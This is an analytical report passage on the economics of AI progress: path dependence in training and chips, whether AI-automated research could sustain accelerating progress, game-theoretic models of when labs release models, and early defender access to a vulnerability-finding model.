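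Whether revenue widens the imbalance depends on how strongly it responds to effort. Suppose a company puts 60 percent of its training effort into programming and 40 percent into everything else, then divides each later year's effort in proportion to the previous year's revenue. If doubling the effort on a subject quadruples its revenue, the imbalance reinforces itself, and programming's share rises to 69 percent the next year and 84 percent the year after. If doubling the effort raises revenue by only 41 percent, the share falls to 55 and then 53 percent. Epoch AI's results show where progress sped up, but not which case better describes OpenAI or Anthropic.

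Chance also played a smaller part here than it did with graphics chips. Checking a sum takes less work than checking a legal argument, so almost any company that built the first reasoning model would probably have started with mathematics and programming. History may have had more influence on how large the imbalance became. Companies have not reversed the choice, but better automatic graders would weaken its effect by making other subjects easier to score.

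### Data centres and the supply of chips

Spending on data centres holds companies to earlier choices because they can't get the money back. According to Epoch AI, AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and demand still exceeds supply.

Suppose a chip costs $30,000, lasts five years and costs $3,000 a year to run. Its full cost is $9,000 a year, but once a company has bought it, switching it off saves only $3,000 a year. Replacing it makes sense only if a new chip can do the same work at a full cost of less than $3,000 a year, a third of the old chip's. Similarly, a company that owes 15 years of rent on a data centre has good reason to keep it full of chips, even if the latest models disappoint. Such commitments can keep compute growing for a while after enthusiasm fades. They also make a fall in revenue more dangerous, because the company has to cut spending elsewhere, perhaps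 on research.

Rapid growth makes old chips matter less. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the annual growth in newly sold computing power at 2.5-fold. At that rate, chips sold in the past year provide about 60 percent of all the computing power ever sold, and chips over three years old provide about 6 percent. A company that wants a different kind of chip can buy it for its next expansion. If sales levelled off and chips lasted five years, only a fifth of the computing power in use would be new each year. Past purchases would therefore constrain companies most after a slowdown, when they might most want to try something else.

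Government decisions affect who can buy chips. Caputo writes that the United States began restricting sales of advanced chips and chip-design tools to Chinese companies in 2022, to deny its adversaries the means to do very large training runs. China can't replace those supplies quickly. A chip factory cost about $7 billion in 2017, by Hooker's figures, and chips based on new materials take 10 to 20 years to develop.

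So far, the shortage seems to have helped keep Chinese models several months behind American ones without changing much about what they can do. It may have influenced their design more. Alibaba and Moonshot adopted hybrid models, which need less memory for long texts, but so did Nvidia and IBM, which had no shortage.

Caputo warned in early 2025 that controls on chips might become less effective as companies relied less on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and more on reasoning. The warning was reasonable, but reinforcement learning and long answers also turned out to need a great deal of compute. The United States could lift the controls quickly, but any factories and software that China had built in the meantime would remain, and its companies might keep using them.

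### Would another route have led to the same place?

Perhaps none of these choices mattered much in the long run. Without graphics chips, someone might have built special chips for neural networks, and without the transformer, someone might have improved the LSTM.

Researchers argued in the 1980s that neural networks needed chips that work in parallel, and several teams built some. Hooker explains that these projects failed because development cost too much and there were too few customers. Video games later created a market for parallel chips. Without games, the idea would probably have survived, but it might have taken much longer for someone to pay for it.

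The xLSTM results likewise show that an improved LSTM can match a transformer, at least up to 7 billion parameters. They don't show that anyone would have found it in 2017, because its designers used data and training recipes from the transformer era and borrowed part of the transformer's layout. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that if the whole field had still been using the older LSTM in 2023, matching the transformer would have taken 352 times as much compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, that is a delay of more than three and a half years. This estimate is compatible with the xLSTM results, because an alternative architecture can exist and still take years to find.

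Larger experiments could settle part of the question. A company could train a transformer, a hybrid and a recurrent model with frontier-scale compute. If the hybrid still needed only half as much compute as the transformer, the pure transformer's long dominance would look more like an accident of timing and tools. If that advantage disappeared, the transformer would look like it had been the better design all along. Each model would need equally careful tuning, which is difficult because researchers have had years of practice with transformers. Gundlach and colleagues point to a training algorithm that seemed much worse than its rival until researchers found the right settings.

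The effect of chips is harder to isolate. If laboratories that train on very different chips independently settled on the same model design, the chips probably wouldn't be the reason. The export controls have created a rough version of this experiment, but the laboratories aren't fully independent, because Chinese and American researchers read the same papers and Chinese companies can learn from American models' answers.

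A company could test why AI has improved faster at checkable tasks like programming than at law or history by spending as much on expert grading in those fields as it spends on training in programming, then comparing the gains. If AI improved just as fast at law, the present imbalance would come mainly from the cost of grading and from what companies chose to pay for. If it improved much more slowly, current training methods would probably favour programming even with equal funding.

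## Can AI research done by AI make progress speed itself up?

AI research done by AI can make progress speed itself up if each improvement increases the research effort more than it increases the difficulty of the next improvement. Estimates fall on both sides of that threshold, and a rough calculation from September 2026 puts current models below it. Researchers call it recursive self-improvement when AI systems help build better AI systems, and full recursive self-improvement when no human takes part.

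METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has doubled doesn't show that the company has crossed the threshold, because help from AI could double the pace once without speeding it up further. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses a stricter test, which it calls self-sustaining acceleration: progress would have to keep speeding up after staff numbers and compute stopped growing.

### The condition for speeding up

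Software efficiency, S, measures how much a company gets out of a fixed set of chips. If S doubles, the same chips can run twice as many copies of an equally good model. A standard formula from the economics of growth links S to research effort, E:

growth rate of S = k × E^a / S^b

Here k is a constant. The exponent a measures how much extra effort helps. It equals 1 if doubling the effort doubles the pace, and is lower if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent b measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

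While people do the research, E grows because companies hire. If AI did all of it on a fixed set of chips, E would grow in proportion to S, because better software would mean more AI researchers. Putting S in place of E gives:

growth rate of S = k × S^(a − b)

The growth rate of S therefore rises if a is greater than b, stays constant if they are equal, and falls if a is smaller. Each doubling of S takes 2^(b − a) times as long as the one before. With a = 1, that is 0.81 times as long if b = 0.7 and 1.23 times as long if b = 1.3.

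The research group Forethought estimates in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that software efficiency doubles about every six months. The table starts from that rate, with a = 1, and follows ten doublings, which make the software about 1,000 times as efficient.

| b | First doubling | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 6 months | 4.9 months | 0.9 months | 2.3 years |
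| 1.0 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.3 | 6 months | 7.4 months | 39 months | 15 years |

With b = 0.7, the formula gives infinite efficiency after 32 months. Nobody expects that, since a fixed set of chips must have some physical limit, but progress could follow the curve for a long way before reaching that limit.

Progress can be fast for a while even as it slows down. In one of Forethought's examples, full automation initially cuts the doubling time for software efficiency to one month, and each later doubling takes 35 percent longer than the one before. The software still becomes about 30 times as efficient within a year.

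The two exponents would be equal only by coincidence. But people could keep progress close to a constant rate by adding restrictions whenever it seemed too fast and removing them whenever it seemed too slow. Forethought compares this to governments imposing and lifting lockdowns during the COVID pandemic.

### Estimates of the returns to research

Economists call the ratio a/b the returns to research, and progress speeds up if it is above 1. Researchers can estimate this ratio while people are still doing the research. If efficiency (S) and effort (E) both grow at constant rates, E^a must grow as fast as S^b, so a/b equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort.

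In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) applied more careful versions of this method to five kinds of software. The chess interval in the table is converted from their standard error.

| Software | Measure of research effort | Returns | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Tests run per day | 0.83 | 0.6–1.1 |
| Computer vision | Authors of papers | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
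| Reinforcement learning | Authors of papers | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| Solvers for logic problems | Authors of papers | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming | Authors of papers | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |

Four of the five intervals include 1, so we can't tell from them whether progress would speed up or slow down. The exception is the interval for solvers of logic problems, which have little in common with training a frontier model.

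The chess engine, Stockfish, has by far the best data, with 255 measurements of efficiency. Because growth wasn't constant, simply dividing its two growth rates would have given returns of 2.4, almost three times the better estimate. For each of the other four, Erdil and colleagues had only one average rate of improvement, so the results depend heavily on their starting assumptions. They also re-examined productivity in the whole American economy and got returns of about 0.25, but even with 66 years of data, they couldn't rule out that their measure of research effort had no effect.

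Ho and Whitfill (2025) extended the method to language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They first measured research effort by the number of papers on language processing and found returns above 1, higher than for computer vision. But this measure misses ideas from other fields, such as a computer vision technique that helped make the transformer possible. They then measured effort by the growth of OpenAI's staff and compute, which implies returns of about 0.96. That measure leaves out academic research, which probably grew more slowly than OpenAI, so the true figure could be higher.

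Forethought raises the estimates by Erdil and colleagues to returns of 1 to 4, because those estimates mostly measure savings in the compute needed to do the same thing, not the ability to do new things. It then lowers the range to 0.5 to 2 to account for a fixed supply of chips. With a = 1, each doubling would take twice as long as the last at the bottom of that range, and 0.71 times as long at the top. A follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, acknowledges that both papers draw heavily on the same estimates, so their agreement adds little evidence.

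### What could hold the loop back

Some research work may stay slow however good AI becomes at the rest. Suppose a project takes ten days, five of them spent on coding. If AI makes coding ten times faster, the project takes five and a half days. If coding becomes instant, the project still takes five days, so faster coding alone can at most double output.

Making the same AI more efficient to run can't raise that limit, but a more capable AI can take over some of the remaining work. If people still had to do a tenth of the original work, output could rise at most tenfold, and if they had to do a hundredth, at most a hundredfold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore models the two kinds of improvement separately. Better technology gives more AI research for each unit of compute, and it also shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do. Whether the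 need for human work stops the acceleration depends partly on how fast that share shrinks, which nobody has measured well.

The model leaves out a second possible bottleneck, the compute needed for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that experiments and other development work used about 90 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, while final training runs used 10 percent. Adding many more AI researchers would achieve little if they all had to share the same chips.

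Ho and Whitfill estimate how much this matters from how laboratories divide their spending. About two thirds of research spending goes on compute, which suggests that a 1 percent increase in compute raises research effort by about 0.67 percent, and a 1 percent increase in labour raises it by about 0.33 percent. If AI supplies more labour but compute stays fixed, the exponent a falls to a third of its value. In the earlier example with a = 1 and b = 0.7, each doubling would then take 1.29 times as long as the last instead of 0.81 times. The same correction brings all their estimates of the returns below 1.

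The correction assumes that labour can partly make up for missing compute. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how far it can in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using wages, compute prices and laboratories' spending. Labour appears to replace compute quite easily in their baseline model, but hardly at all in an alternative model where experiments have to grow along with frontier models. The same data therefore support either conclusion, depending on whether useful experiments must be nearly as large as the models they are meant to improve.

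Forethought gives several reasons why small experiments might be enough. More efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. AI researchers could also plan experiments more carefully, check them for bugs and stop them as soon as the result was clear. These savings are plausible, but Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage grows with scale, which suggests that small experiments can miss some of the most valuable ideas.

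Ho and Whitfill propose settling this by giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing what they discover. Until someone runs that experiment, the compute bottleneck seems a stronger objection than the human one, because better AI can take over human tasks but can't by itself supply more chips. In Anthropic's own scenario for full recursive self-improvement, as described in The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, compute still limits the pace. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) is more confident that the feedback could overcome such obstacles, though it calls the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed.

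In practice, companies would keep buying chips. Better models bring in revenue and investment, which pay for more compute, so progress could speed up through this slower loop even if software improvements alone couldn't sustain the speedup.

Training also takes time. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, compares AI improving AI to a microphone near a loudspeaker. The sound gets louder in steps, because it has to travel through the air before the microphone can pick it up again. Ord calls the time each loop takes the generation time, and proves that AI capability can't become infinite in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough.

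Suppose each doubling of efficiency requires a new model, and a new model takes at least three months. In the example with b = 0.7, the doublings would shorten from six months to just over three, then take three months each from the fifth onwards. Progress would then be steady at twice the old rate, though it could still speed up if each new model brought a larger improvement than the last. Forethought replies that companies could also shorten training. If efficiency rose 30-fold, they could train in a third of the time and use the remaining factor of ten to make the model better.

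AI may also speed up only some parts of the research. If two processes each account for half the cost of training and AI makes one of them free, the cost halves and then stops falling. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls such temporary accelerations growth spurts. While it is happening, a growth spurt would look just like the start of a lasting acceleration.

### How close current models are

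The same paper estimates that, for progress to sustain its own acceleration, each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise research effort by about 15 percent. It assumes returns to research of 1, because both efficiency and research effort have roughly tripled each year, and estimates that a 1 percent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index. Those 0.065 points would therefore have to raise research effort by 1 percent.

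Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain from Claude Mythos Preview. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* spreads that gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, which gives about 9 percent per point, well short of 15 percent. Even 9 percent is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Todd reports that Ryan Greenblatt puts the true gain at about 1.6-fold, which would be only 3 percent per point.

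But the 15 percent threshold is uncertain. If the returns to research were 2, the threshold would fall to about 8 percent, and the staff's figure would exceed it. If a tenfold gain in efficiency were worth 9 index points, the value Ho and colleagues found for compute in Meta's models, the threshold would rise to about 26 percent. The assumed returns of 1 also come from dividing two growth rates, the method that gave a figure almost three times too high for Stockfish.

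An average since early 2025 could also hide a recent increase. The move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so each new point may help them more than the last. The calculation is reasonable evidence that progress was not sustaining its own acceleration over the whole period, but it can't show whether this was still true by the end of 2026.

### What Anthropic's figures measure

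Anthropic's June 2026 report *When AI builds itself* put Claude's share of the code added to the company's production software in May at more than 80 percent, up from the low single digits before February 2025. State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* corrects a popular post that misreported this as a claim about 80 percent of the company's engineers. The Decoder's headline gives a higher share of the code, over 90 percent.

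The share of code that AI writes doesn't measure how much more work gets done. If Claude writes four fifths of Anthropic's code, the company could be producing five times as much code as before, if people write as much as they used to, or the same amount, if people write a fifth as much.

The volume of code is a little more informative. Anthropic's engineers added about eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Suppose coding used to take half of their time. If every project needed code and other work in fixed proportions, output could at most double, and any code beyond that would have little value. If extra code could partly replace other work, so that output grew with the square root of the amount of code, output would rise 2.8-fold. Neither figure accounts for limits on compute, and AI may use more lines to do the same job.

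Anthropic also tested Claude's research judgement by asking it to choose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's choice was better than the human researcher's 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This bears more directly on self-improvement, because choosing what to try next could remain a bottleneck once coding is fast. But people are most likely to choose badly at difficult points, so the test may overstate how well Claude would compare with researchers over a whole project.

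Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 with its coding tool, Claude Code. In a typical session, people still made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. The sessions covered many occupations, so they may not reflect how Anthropic's own researchers work.

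Controlled experiments could measure the gain directly, but they have become harder to run as developers rely more on AI. In early 2025, METR randomly decided which tasks experienced programmers could use AI for, and found that AI made them 19 percent slower. When METR (2026) repeated the experiment with later tools, returning programmers took 18 percent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. New recruits took only 4 percent less. These later figures probably understate the benefit, because some programmers refused to take part if it meant working without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without it.

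The available figures therefore show that AI does much more of the work than it did a year earlier, but they don't show how much faster the research goes. AI could also speed up research substantially before it automates all of it. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR criticised the company for overlooking this possibility.

### When a small lead grows

While people do the research, an early lead in software tends to fade. Suppose two companies increase their research effort at the same rate, and one is slightly ahead. The leader has already found more of the easy ideas, so it improves more slowly than its rival. With b = 0.7 and efficiency doubling every six months, the percentage lead halves about every nine months.

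If AI does the research and a is greater than b, the lead grows instead, because the company with better software also has more AI researchers. The next table shows what happens to a rival that starts three months behind and never copies the leader. In every row, a = 1 and the leader's first doubling takes six months.

| b | Leader's efficiency relative to rival's at the start | Two years later |
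|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 2.9 times |
| 1.0 | 1.41 times | 1.41 times |
| 1.3 | 1.51 times | 1.23 times |

The rival stays three months behind in every row because it follows the same path later. With b = 0.7, that constant lag leaves it further and further behind in efficiency. If a tenfold gain in efficiency adds 9 index points, as a tenfold gain in compute does, the gap grows from about 1 point to about 4. A company that paused for three months while an equal rival carried on would fall behind in the same way.

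The delay itself could also grow if the leader used its advantage to win customers and buy more chips. Ord warns that a widening gap would make it more likely that one company ends up far ahead of all the others. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* similarly predicts that small differences in technical skill could turn into large differences in power, between countries as well as companies.

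An early choice about what to train models on could have a similar effect. Improvements to algorithms are often easy to check, as is work in programming and mathematics, which companies train their models on. Progress in these subjects could therefore speed itself up while progress in law or history did not. The imbalance might last, although a model that was good only at improving algorithms could discover a better way of learning that helped with everything else.

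Copying can slow or reverse the growth of a lead. With b = 0.7 and no copying, a small percentage lead at first grows by about 3 percent of its size each month. If the rival's copying closes 15 percent of the gap each month, as in the earlier example of distillation, the lead shrinks. But two years later the growth rate would be about 13 percent a month, and copying at the same rate would soon be unable to offset it. That would happen sooner if the leader used its best models only for its own research and released nothing for rivals to learn from.

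## How does competition decide when a model is released?

Competition can bring releases forward, because the first company to offer a new ability may win customers who then stay. It can also delay them, because a company that waits can see how a rival's model fares before risking its own. History can also affect release dates, but only if the companies face more than one equilibrium.

### One equilibrium or two

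Suppose two companies, A and B, have each finished a model and must decide whether to release it now or test it for another quarter. The table shows A's payoffs, and B's are symmetric.

| | B waits | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 6 | 1 |
| A releases | 5 | 4 |

Companies A and B each do better by making the same choice as the other, so both waiting and both releasing early are equilibria. Both would prefer that they both wait, but if they are already releasing early, neither can change that alone.

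A's best choice depends on what it expects B to do. If B waits with probability p, waiting is worth 1 + 5p to A on average and releasing is worth 4 + p, so waiting is better only if p is above 75 percent. Suppose both companies have waited for years, until each hears a false rumour and comes to believe there is a 30 percent chance that the other will release. That puts p at 70 percent, so both release. Each then expects the other to release again next time, and both may keep releasing long after they learn that the rumour was false.

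Now suppose that a company that releases alone gets 7 instead of 5. Releasing is then better for each company whatever the other does, so both release and get 4 each, although they could have had 6 each by waiting. History no longer matters, because companies that had always waited would make the same choice as companies that had always raced. A forecaster who knew the payoffs could predict the release without knowing the past. With a payoff of 5, the forecaster would also need to know what the companies expect of each other, and a forecast that had been right for years could fail after a small event.

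As the payoff from releasing alone rises, a custom of waiting becomes fragile before it becomes impossible. If that payoff is 5.5, each company has to be 86 percent sure that the other will wait for waiting to make sense. If it is 6, each has to be certain.

Other games can have two equilibria under a wide range of conditions. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players choose between safe and unsafe development. Only unsafe development is an equilibrium when the maximum risk of disaster is below 51.5 percent, and only safe development is an equilibrium when it is above 92.1 percent. Both are equilibria between those values.

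### How fear of missing out works

The payoffs in the first example are invented, but *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) derives such payoffs from the risk that a model is unsafe. In its game, two companies can each release a model in the first of two periods, or test it privately and decide in the second whether to release it. Tests can miss a problem but never give a false alarm. An unsafe model does harm in the period when it is released, and the company then withdraws it. The two models' risks may be correlated because companies use similar methods. If one company releases first and its model is safe, the company keeps more than half the market after its rival joins.

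For example, suppose a safe model earns $1 billion per period for a company with the market to itself, and an unsafe one costs it $1 billion. There is a 55 percent chance that both models are unsafe and a 45 percent chance that both are safe. Tests are perfect, and companies that are in the market together split profits and losses equally. The table shows one company's expected profit in millions of dollars, depending on the market share a first mover keeps.

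| First mover's share | Both wait | Both release | Release alone | Wait while rival releases | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 225 | 175 | 170 | 180 | Both wait |
| 70% | 225 | 175 | 215 | 135 | Either |
| 80% | 225 | 175 | 260 | 90 | Both release |

If both companies wait, each has a 45 percent chance of earning $500 million in the second period, or $225 million on average. If both release immediately, each also expects to lose $50 million in the first period. A company that releases alone expects to lose $100 million in the first period, because no rival shares the loss. A company therefore loses less by releasing early when its rival does too, which is why a share of 70 percent allows two equilibria. Choi and colleagues call the worse one a race to the bottom driven by fear of missing out.

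This can make release customs hard to reverse. Suppose the companies play the game again with each new generation of models, and each expects the other to do what it did last time. If they start by waiting, they will switch to releasing early once the first mover's share rises above 72 percent. They will keep releasing early if the share falls back to 70 percent, and will start waiting again only if it falls below 61 percent.

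Similar technology makes early release more likely in this example. If the two models' risks were independent, both would be safe only 20 percent of the time instead of 45. A first mover would face a safe rival less often in the second period, so it would gain less from its larger share. Even if that share were 80 percent, both waiting would again be an equilibrium.

Better testing can also make waiting possible. With a share of 70 percent and tests that miss one unsafe model in 20, each company would expect $198 million if both waited, but either could expect $215 million by releasing alone. Both would therefore release, and each would expect only $175 million. In this example, waiting is an equilibrium for the two companies only if tests catch over 98 percent of unsafe models.

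The chance that the model is unsafe is as high as 55 percent in this example only because the example sets the loss from an unsafe model equal to the profit from a safe one. Early release loses money on average once the risk exceeds 1 / (1 + L), where L is the loss divided by the profit. If an unsafe model cost 19 times as much as a safe one earned, the same conflict would begin at a risk of 5 percent.

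### When each company waits for the other

A company can also learn about its own model's safety from a rival's release, without doing more testing itself. Suppose the company starts with a 50 percent chance that its model is unsafe, its tests catch 80 percent of unsafe models, and the correlation between its risk and its rival's is 0.5. If its tests find nothing, the risk falls to 17 percent. The risk then falls to 6 percent if the rival's model proves safe, or rises to 38 percent if it proves unsafe.

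Companies may therefore release too little. Suppose each model has a 60 percent chance of being unsafe, the two are again either both safe or both unsafe, and tests catch only three quarters of unsafe models. A first mover keeps 60 percent of the market. With the same profits and losses as before, the payoffs in millions of dollars are:

| | Rival waits | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | 69 | 160 |
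| Company releases | 40 | 100 |

Waiting is better whatever the rival does, so both companies wait and expect $69 million each. If both released, each would expect $100 million, because they would learn for certain whether their models were safe. But each would rather let the other release and pay for that information.

If the risk is 57 percent instead of 60, one company releases and the other waits. If its rival waits, a company expects $118 million from releasing and $90 million from waiting. If its rival releases, it expects $145 million from releasing and $172 million from waiting. There are two equilibria, one with each company going first. A forecaster could predict that one of the companies will release in the first period, but past events might decide which one.

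Choi and colleagues find that as the risk of a model being unsafe rises, the usual problem shifts from releasing too early to waiting too long. Suppose the loss from an unsafe model equals the profit from a safe one, both periods count equally, and a first mover keeps 80 percent of the market. Below a risk of 50 percent, both companies release immediately, which also maximises their joint profit. Between 50 and about 62 percent, they may release too early. Between about 62 and 73 percent, they may wait too long in the hope of learning from each other. Above 73 percent, both wait, which is also best for them jointly. Whether either problem occurs within its range also depends on the tests and the correlation.

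That classification also assumes that when there are two equilibria, one where both companies wait and one where both release, the companies settle on the one that earns them more. Choi and colleagues point out that without this assumption, fear of missing out makes early release possible in many more cases, even when the two models' risks are independent.

"Too early" here means earlier than would maximise the companies' joint profit, and society might prefer another date. If an unsafe model would do very great harm and the two periods count about equally, society also prefers both companies to wait. If customers benefit a lot from safe models and the harm is modest, society may prefer an earlier release.

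### What being first is worth

Much depends on the first mover's share in these examples, and Choi and colleagues give several reasons it might be large. Customers' prompts and corrections can help a company improve its model, which attracts more customers. A company with a better model can use it to build the next one. Customers may also find it hard to leave.

*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) describes what a customer could lose by leaving, such as saved conversations, connections to other software, and prompts and tests written for one model. It cites an estimate that moving more work to open-weight models would be worth about $25 billion a year to the global AI economy. These losses may help explain why customers haven't moved, though they could also doubt the models' quality or security. But a large enough price difference can outweigh the losses.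 The startup Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a small survey of chatbot users, found that 56 percent of ChatGPT's users had been using it for more than 18 months. It attributes ChatGPT's position to this early start rather than to more satisfied users. But the 100 users who had started with ChatGPT rated it 4.16 on average, while the 39 who had tried another chatbot first rated it 2.82. Starting with ChatGPT may have made people like it more, or those who disliked it may already have left.

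Data on developers' usage suggest a narrower advantage. *State of AI* (2026) analyses usage on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. Most users soon stop using any given model, but some stay for a long time with the first model that could do a task they needed. A model released when others are already good enough keeps few users. Releasing a model before competitors may therefore matter less than being the first to solve a problem.

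If so, the first mover's share changes from one release to the next. A company whose model can do valuable work that no other model can might keep 80 percent of a new market, while one that releases an ordinary update two weeks before its rival might keep barely more than half. The same two companies could then face one equilibrium with this year's models and two with next year's.

### A race to be first

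While Choi and colleagues allow only two release dates, Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, lets companies release at any time. A company's AI model improves as the company works on it, quickly at first and then more slowly, but waiting postpones income. The first company to release gets the larger share of the market.

In Qi's numerical example, a first mover gets 70 percent of the market and the other company gets 30 percent. With time measured in years, a company that releases at time t gets:

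payoff = market share × e^(−0.1t) × (1 − e^(−t))

The middle term reduces the value of later income, and the last term is the model's quality, which approaches 1. A company with no rival would release after 2.4 years, when quality reaches 0.91. With a rival, the first release comes after 0.38 years, or less than five months, when quality is only 0.32. A company then gets 0.21 whether it leads with a poor model or follows with a good one at 2.4 years. Each company would rather follow before that point and lead after it.

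The size of the first mover's advantage has a large effect. If the first mover gets 55 percent of the market instead of 70, the first release comes after about 1.05 years, with a quality of 0.65.

In Qi's example, one company should release first and the other about two years later. If both release after 0.38 years, they split the market and get 0.15 each, whereas either could get 0.21 by waiting until 2.4 years. The example therefore doesn't support Qi's conclusion that both release at the same early date, or the prediction that rival models will come out in clusters. Fear of missing out explains clusters better, because it makes releasing more attractive when a rival releases too. In Qi's race, the payoffs determine the date of the first release, but chance or history can determine which company releases first.

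Qi also argues that a compulsory waiting period would make released models worse if companies had to stop improving them during the wait, because companies would rush to finish sooner. But a fixed delay reduces the value of leading and the value of following by the same percentage, so it doesn't change when the two values are equal. Under Qi's equations, companies would stop work at the same point as before and release the same models later.

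### More rivals and unknown payoffs

A custom of waiting is harder to maintain with more companies. Suppose there are five companies in the first example, and a single early release reduces the payoff for waiting to 1. Waiting is worthwhile only if the probability that all rivals wait is at least 75 percent. One rival that waits with a probability of 90 percent easily meets that threshold, but if four rivals each wait with that probability, independently of the others, all four wait only 66 percent of the time. Each would have to wait with a probability of at least 93 percent.

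Qi also finds that more companies lead to earlier releases. With three companies, the first release in the example comes after about two months. But this result assumes that the first mover keeps 70 percent of the market however many rivals it has, so each follower gets less as companies are added. If each follower instead got three sevenths of the leader's share, as in the two-company case, adding companies would not change the date.

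According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), having more laboratories raises the threshold each must meet before racing is worthwhile. Each may then put a smaller share of its compute into research, though the total risk still rises in the paper's calibrated cases. More rivals could therefore bring releases forward without making each laboratory work faster.

Companies also don't know each other's payoffs. In the first example, A may not know whether B would earn 5 or 7 from releasing alone. If B would earn 7, it will certainly release. A should therefore release if it thinks there is more than a 25 percent chance that B would earn 7, even if A would earn only 5 from releasing alone and would prefer both to wait.

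Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study a similar problem: when to stop developing AI. In their model, when the risk is high, each of two companies wants to stop only if the other stops too. If neither trusts the other to be rational, both continue until disaster. With moderate trust, stopping immediately and never stopping are both equilibria. Faster news of what a rival is doing can help, but it can also tempt each company to wait for the other to stop first.

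Competition may also affect the risk itself. Choi and colleagues treat the risk as fixed, but companies can spend money to make their models safer. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) analyses companies that build on a shared provider's technology, and finds that competition leads them to invest more in safety than would maximise their joint profit. But competition also reduces their profits, which limits what they can afford to invest. If safety wins customers, a company may have a commercial reason to test for longer and release later.

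### Releases that can't be undone

In the game by Choi and colleagues, releasing a model early is much less costly if the company can withdraw it later. With a 55 percent risk, a company that has the market to itself expects to gain $350 million over two periods if it can withdraw an unsafe model after the first, and to lose $200 million if it can't. Irreversible releases should therefore make companies more cautious, provided they have to pay for the continuing harm.

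Companies can withdraw a model that runs on their own computers, but not one whose parameters people have downloaded. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) counts this as a drawback of releasing open-weight models, but also points out that holding a model back delays only those who can't get something similar elsewhere. Criminals or governments may steal the model, copy it through distillation or use a foreign one, while the people who maintain ordinary software may have to wait. Restricting a model could therefore delay its defensive uses more than its most dangerous ones.

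### Letting defenders go first

Companies can also give different people access at different times. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) studies a laboratory whose new model is good at finding security flaws. The laboratory can release the model to everyone, withhold it from everyone, or let defenders use it for a while before attackers can.

Attackers have fewer steps to complete than defenders. An attacker has to find a flaw and write code that exploits it, while a defender has to find the flaw, write, test and ship a repair, and then wait about nine weeks for customers to install it. Landolt and colleagues estimate the chance that each step succeeds in a given week with Claude Opus 4.6 and with the newer Mythos Preview. Their estimates imply the following average times for a single flaw, assuming the attacker doesn't work backwards from a shipped repair.

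| Who has the new model | Attacker is ready | Defender ships a repair |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Everybody | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Only the defender | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Releasing a model to everyone speeds up both attackers and defenders, but it increases the attacker's lead. If only the defender has the new model, the defender is ahead on average. When there are two flaws at once, Landolt and colleagues find that the laboratory does best by giving defenders the model 24 weeks early, which reduces the frequency of attacks by about a fifth compared with an immediate public release.

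How long this head start should be is much less certain than whether defenders should get one. Early access for defenders was the best choice in 80 to 95 percent of simulations that varied the estimated success rates. But the best head start was about 12 weeks when there was only one flaw, and its length also depends on an assumed cost of delay. The success rates are estimates from a panel of five simulated security experts, all run on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, not direct measurements.

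Landolt and colleagues leave competition between laboratories for later work, but competition could shorten the head start considerably. In August 2026, several companies' best released models were only four to six months behind the record. A laboratory that waited 24 weeks could lose most or all of such a lead. If a rival then released a similar model to everybody, attackers could use that one instead, and the laboratory would lose customers by waiting longer without protecting anyone.

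Early access also helps only if defenders use it in time. In Commey's analysis, they have to put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders do this at a rate of m per year, attackers find a substitute at a rate of s per year, and the head start lasts w years, the probability of success is:

m / (m + s) × (1 − e^(−(m + s) × w))

Commey's baseline is s = 0.95, which means attackers take a little over a year on average. A 24-week head start succeeds about 73 percent of the time if defenders take three months on average, and about 30 percent of the time if they take a year.

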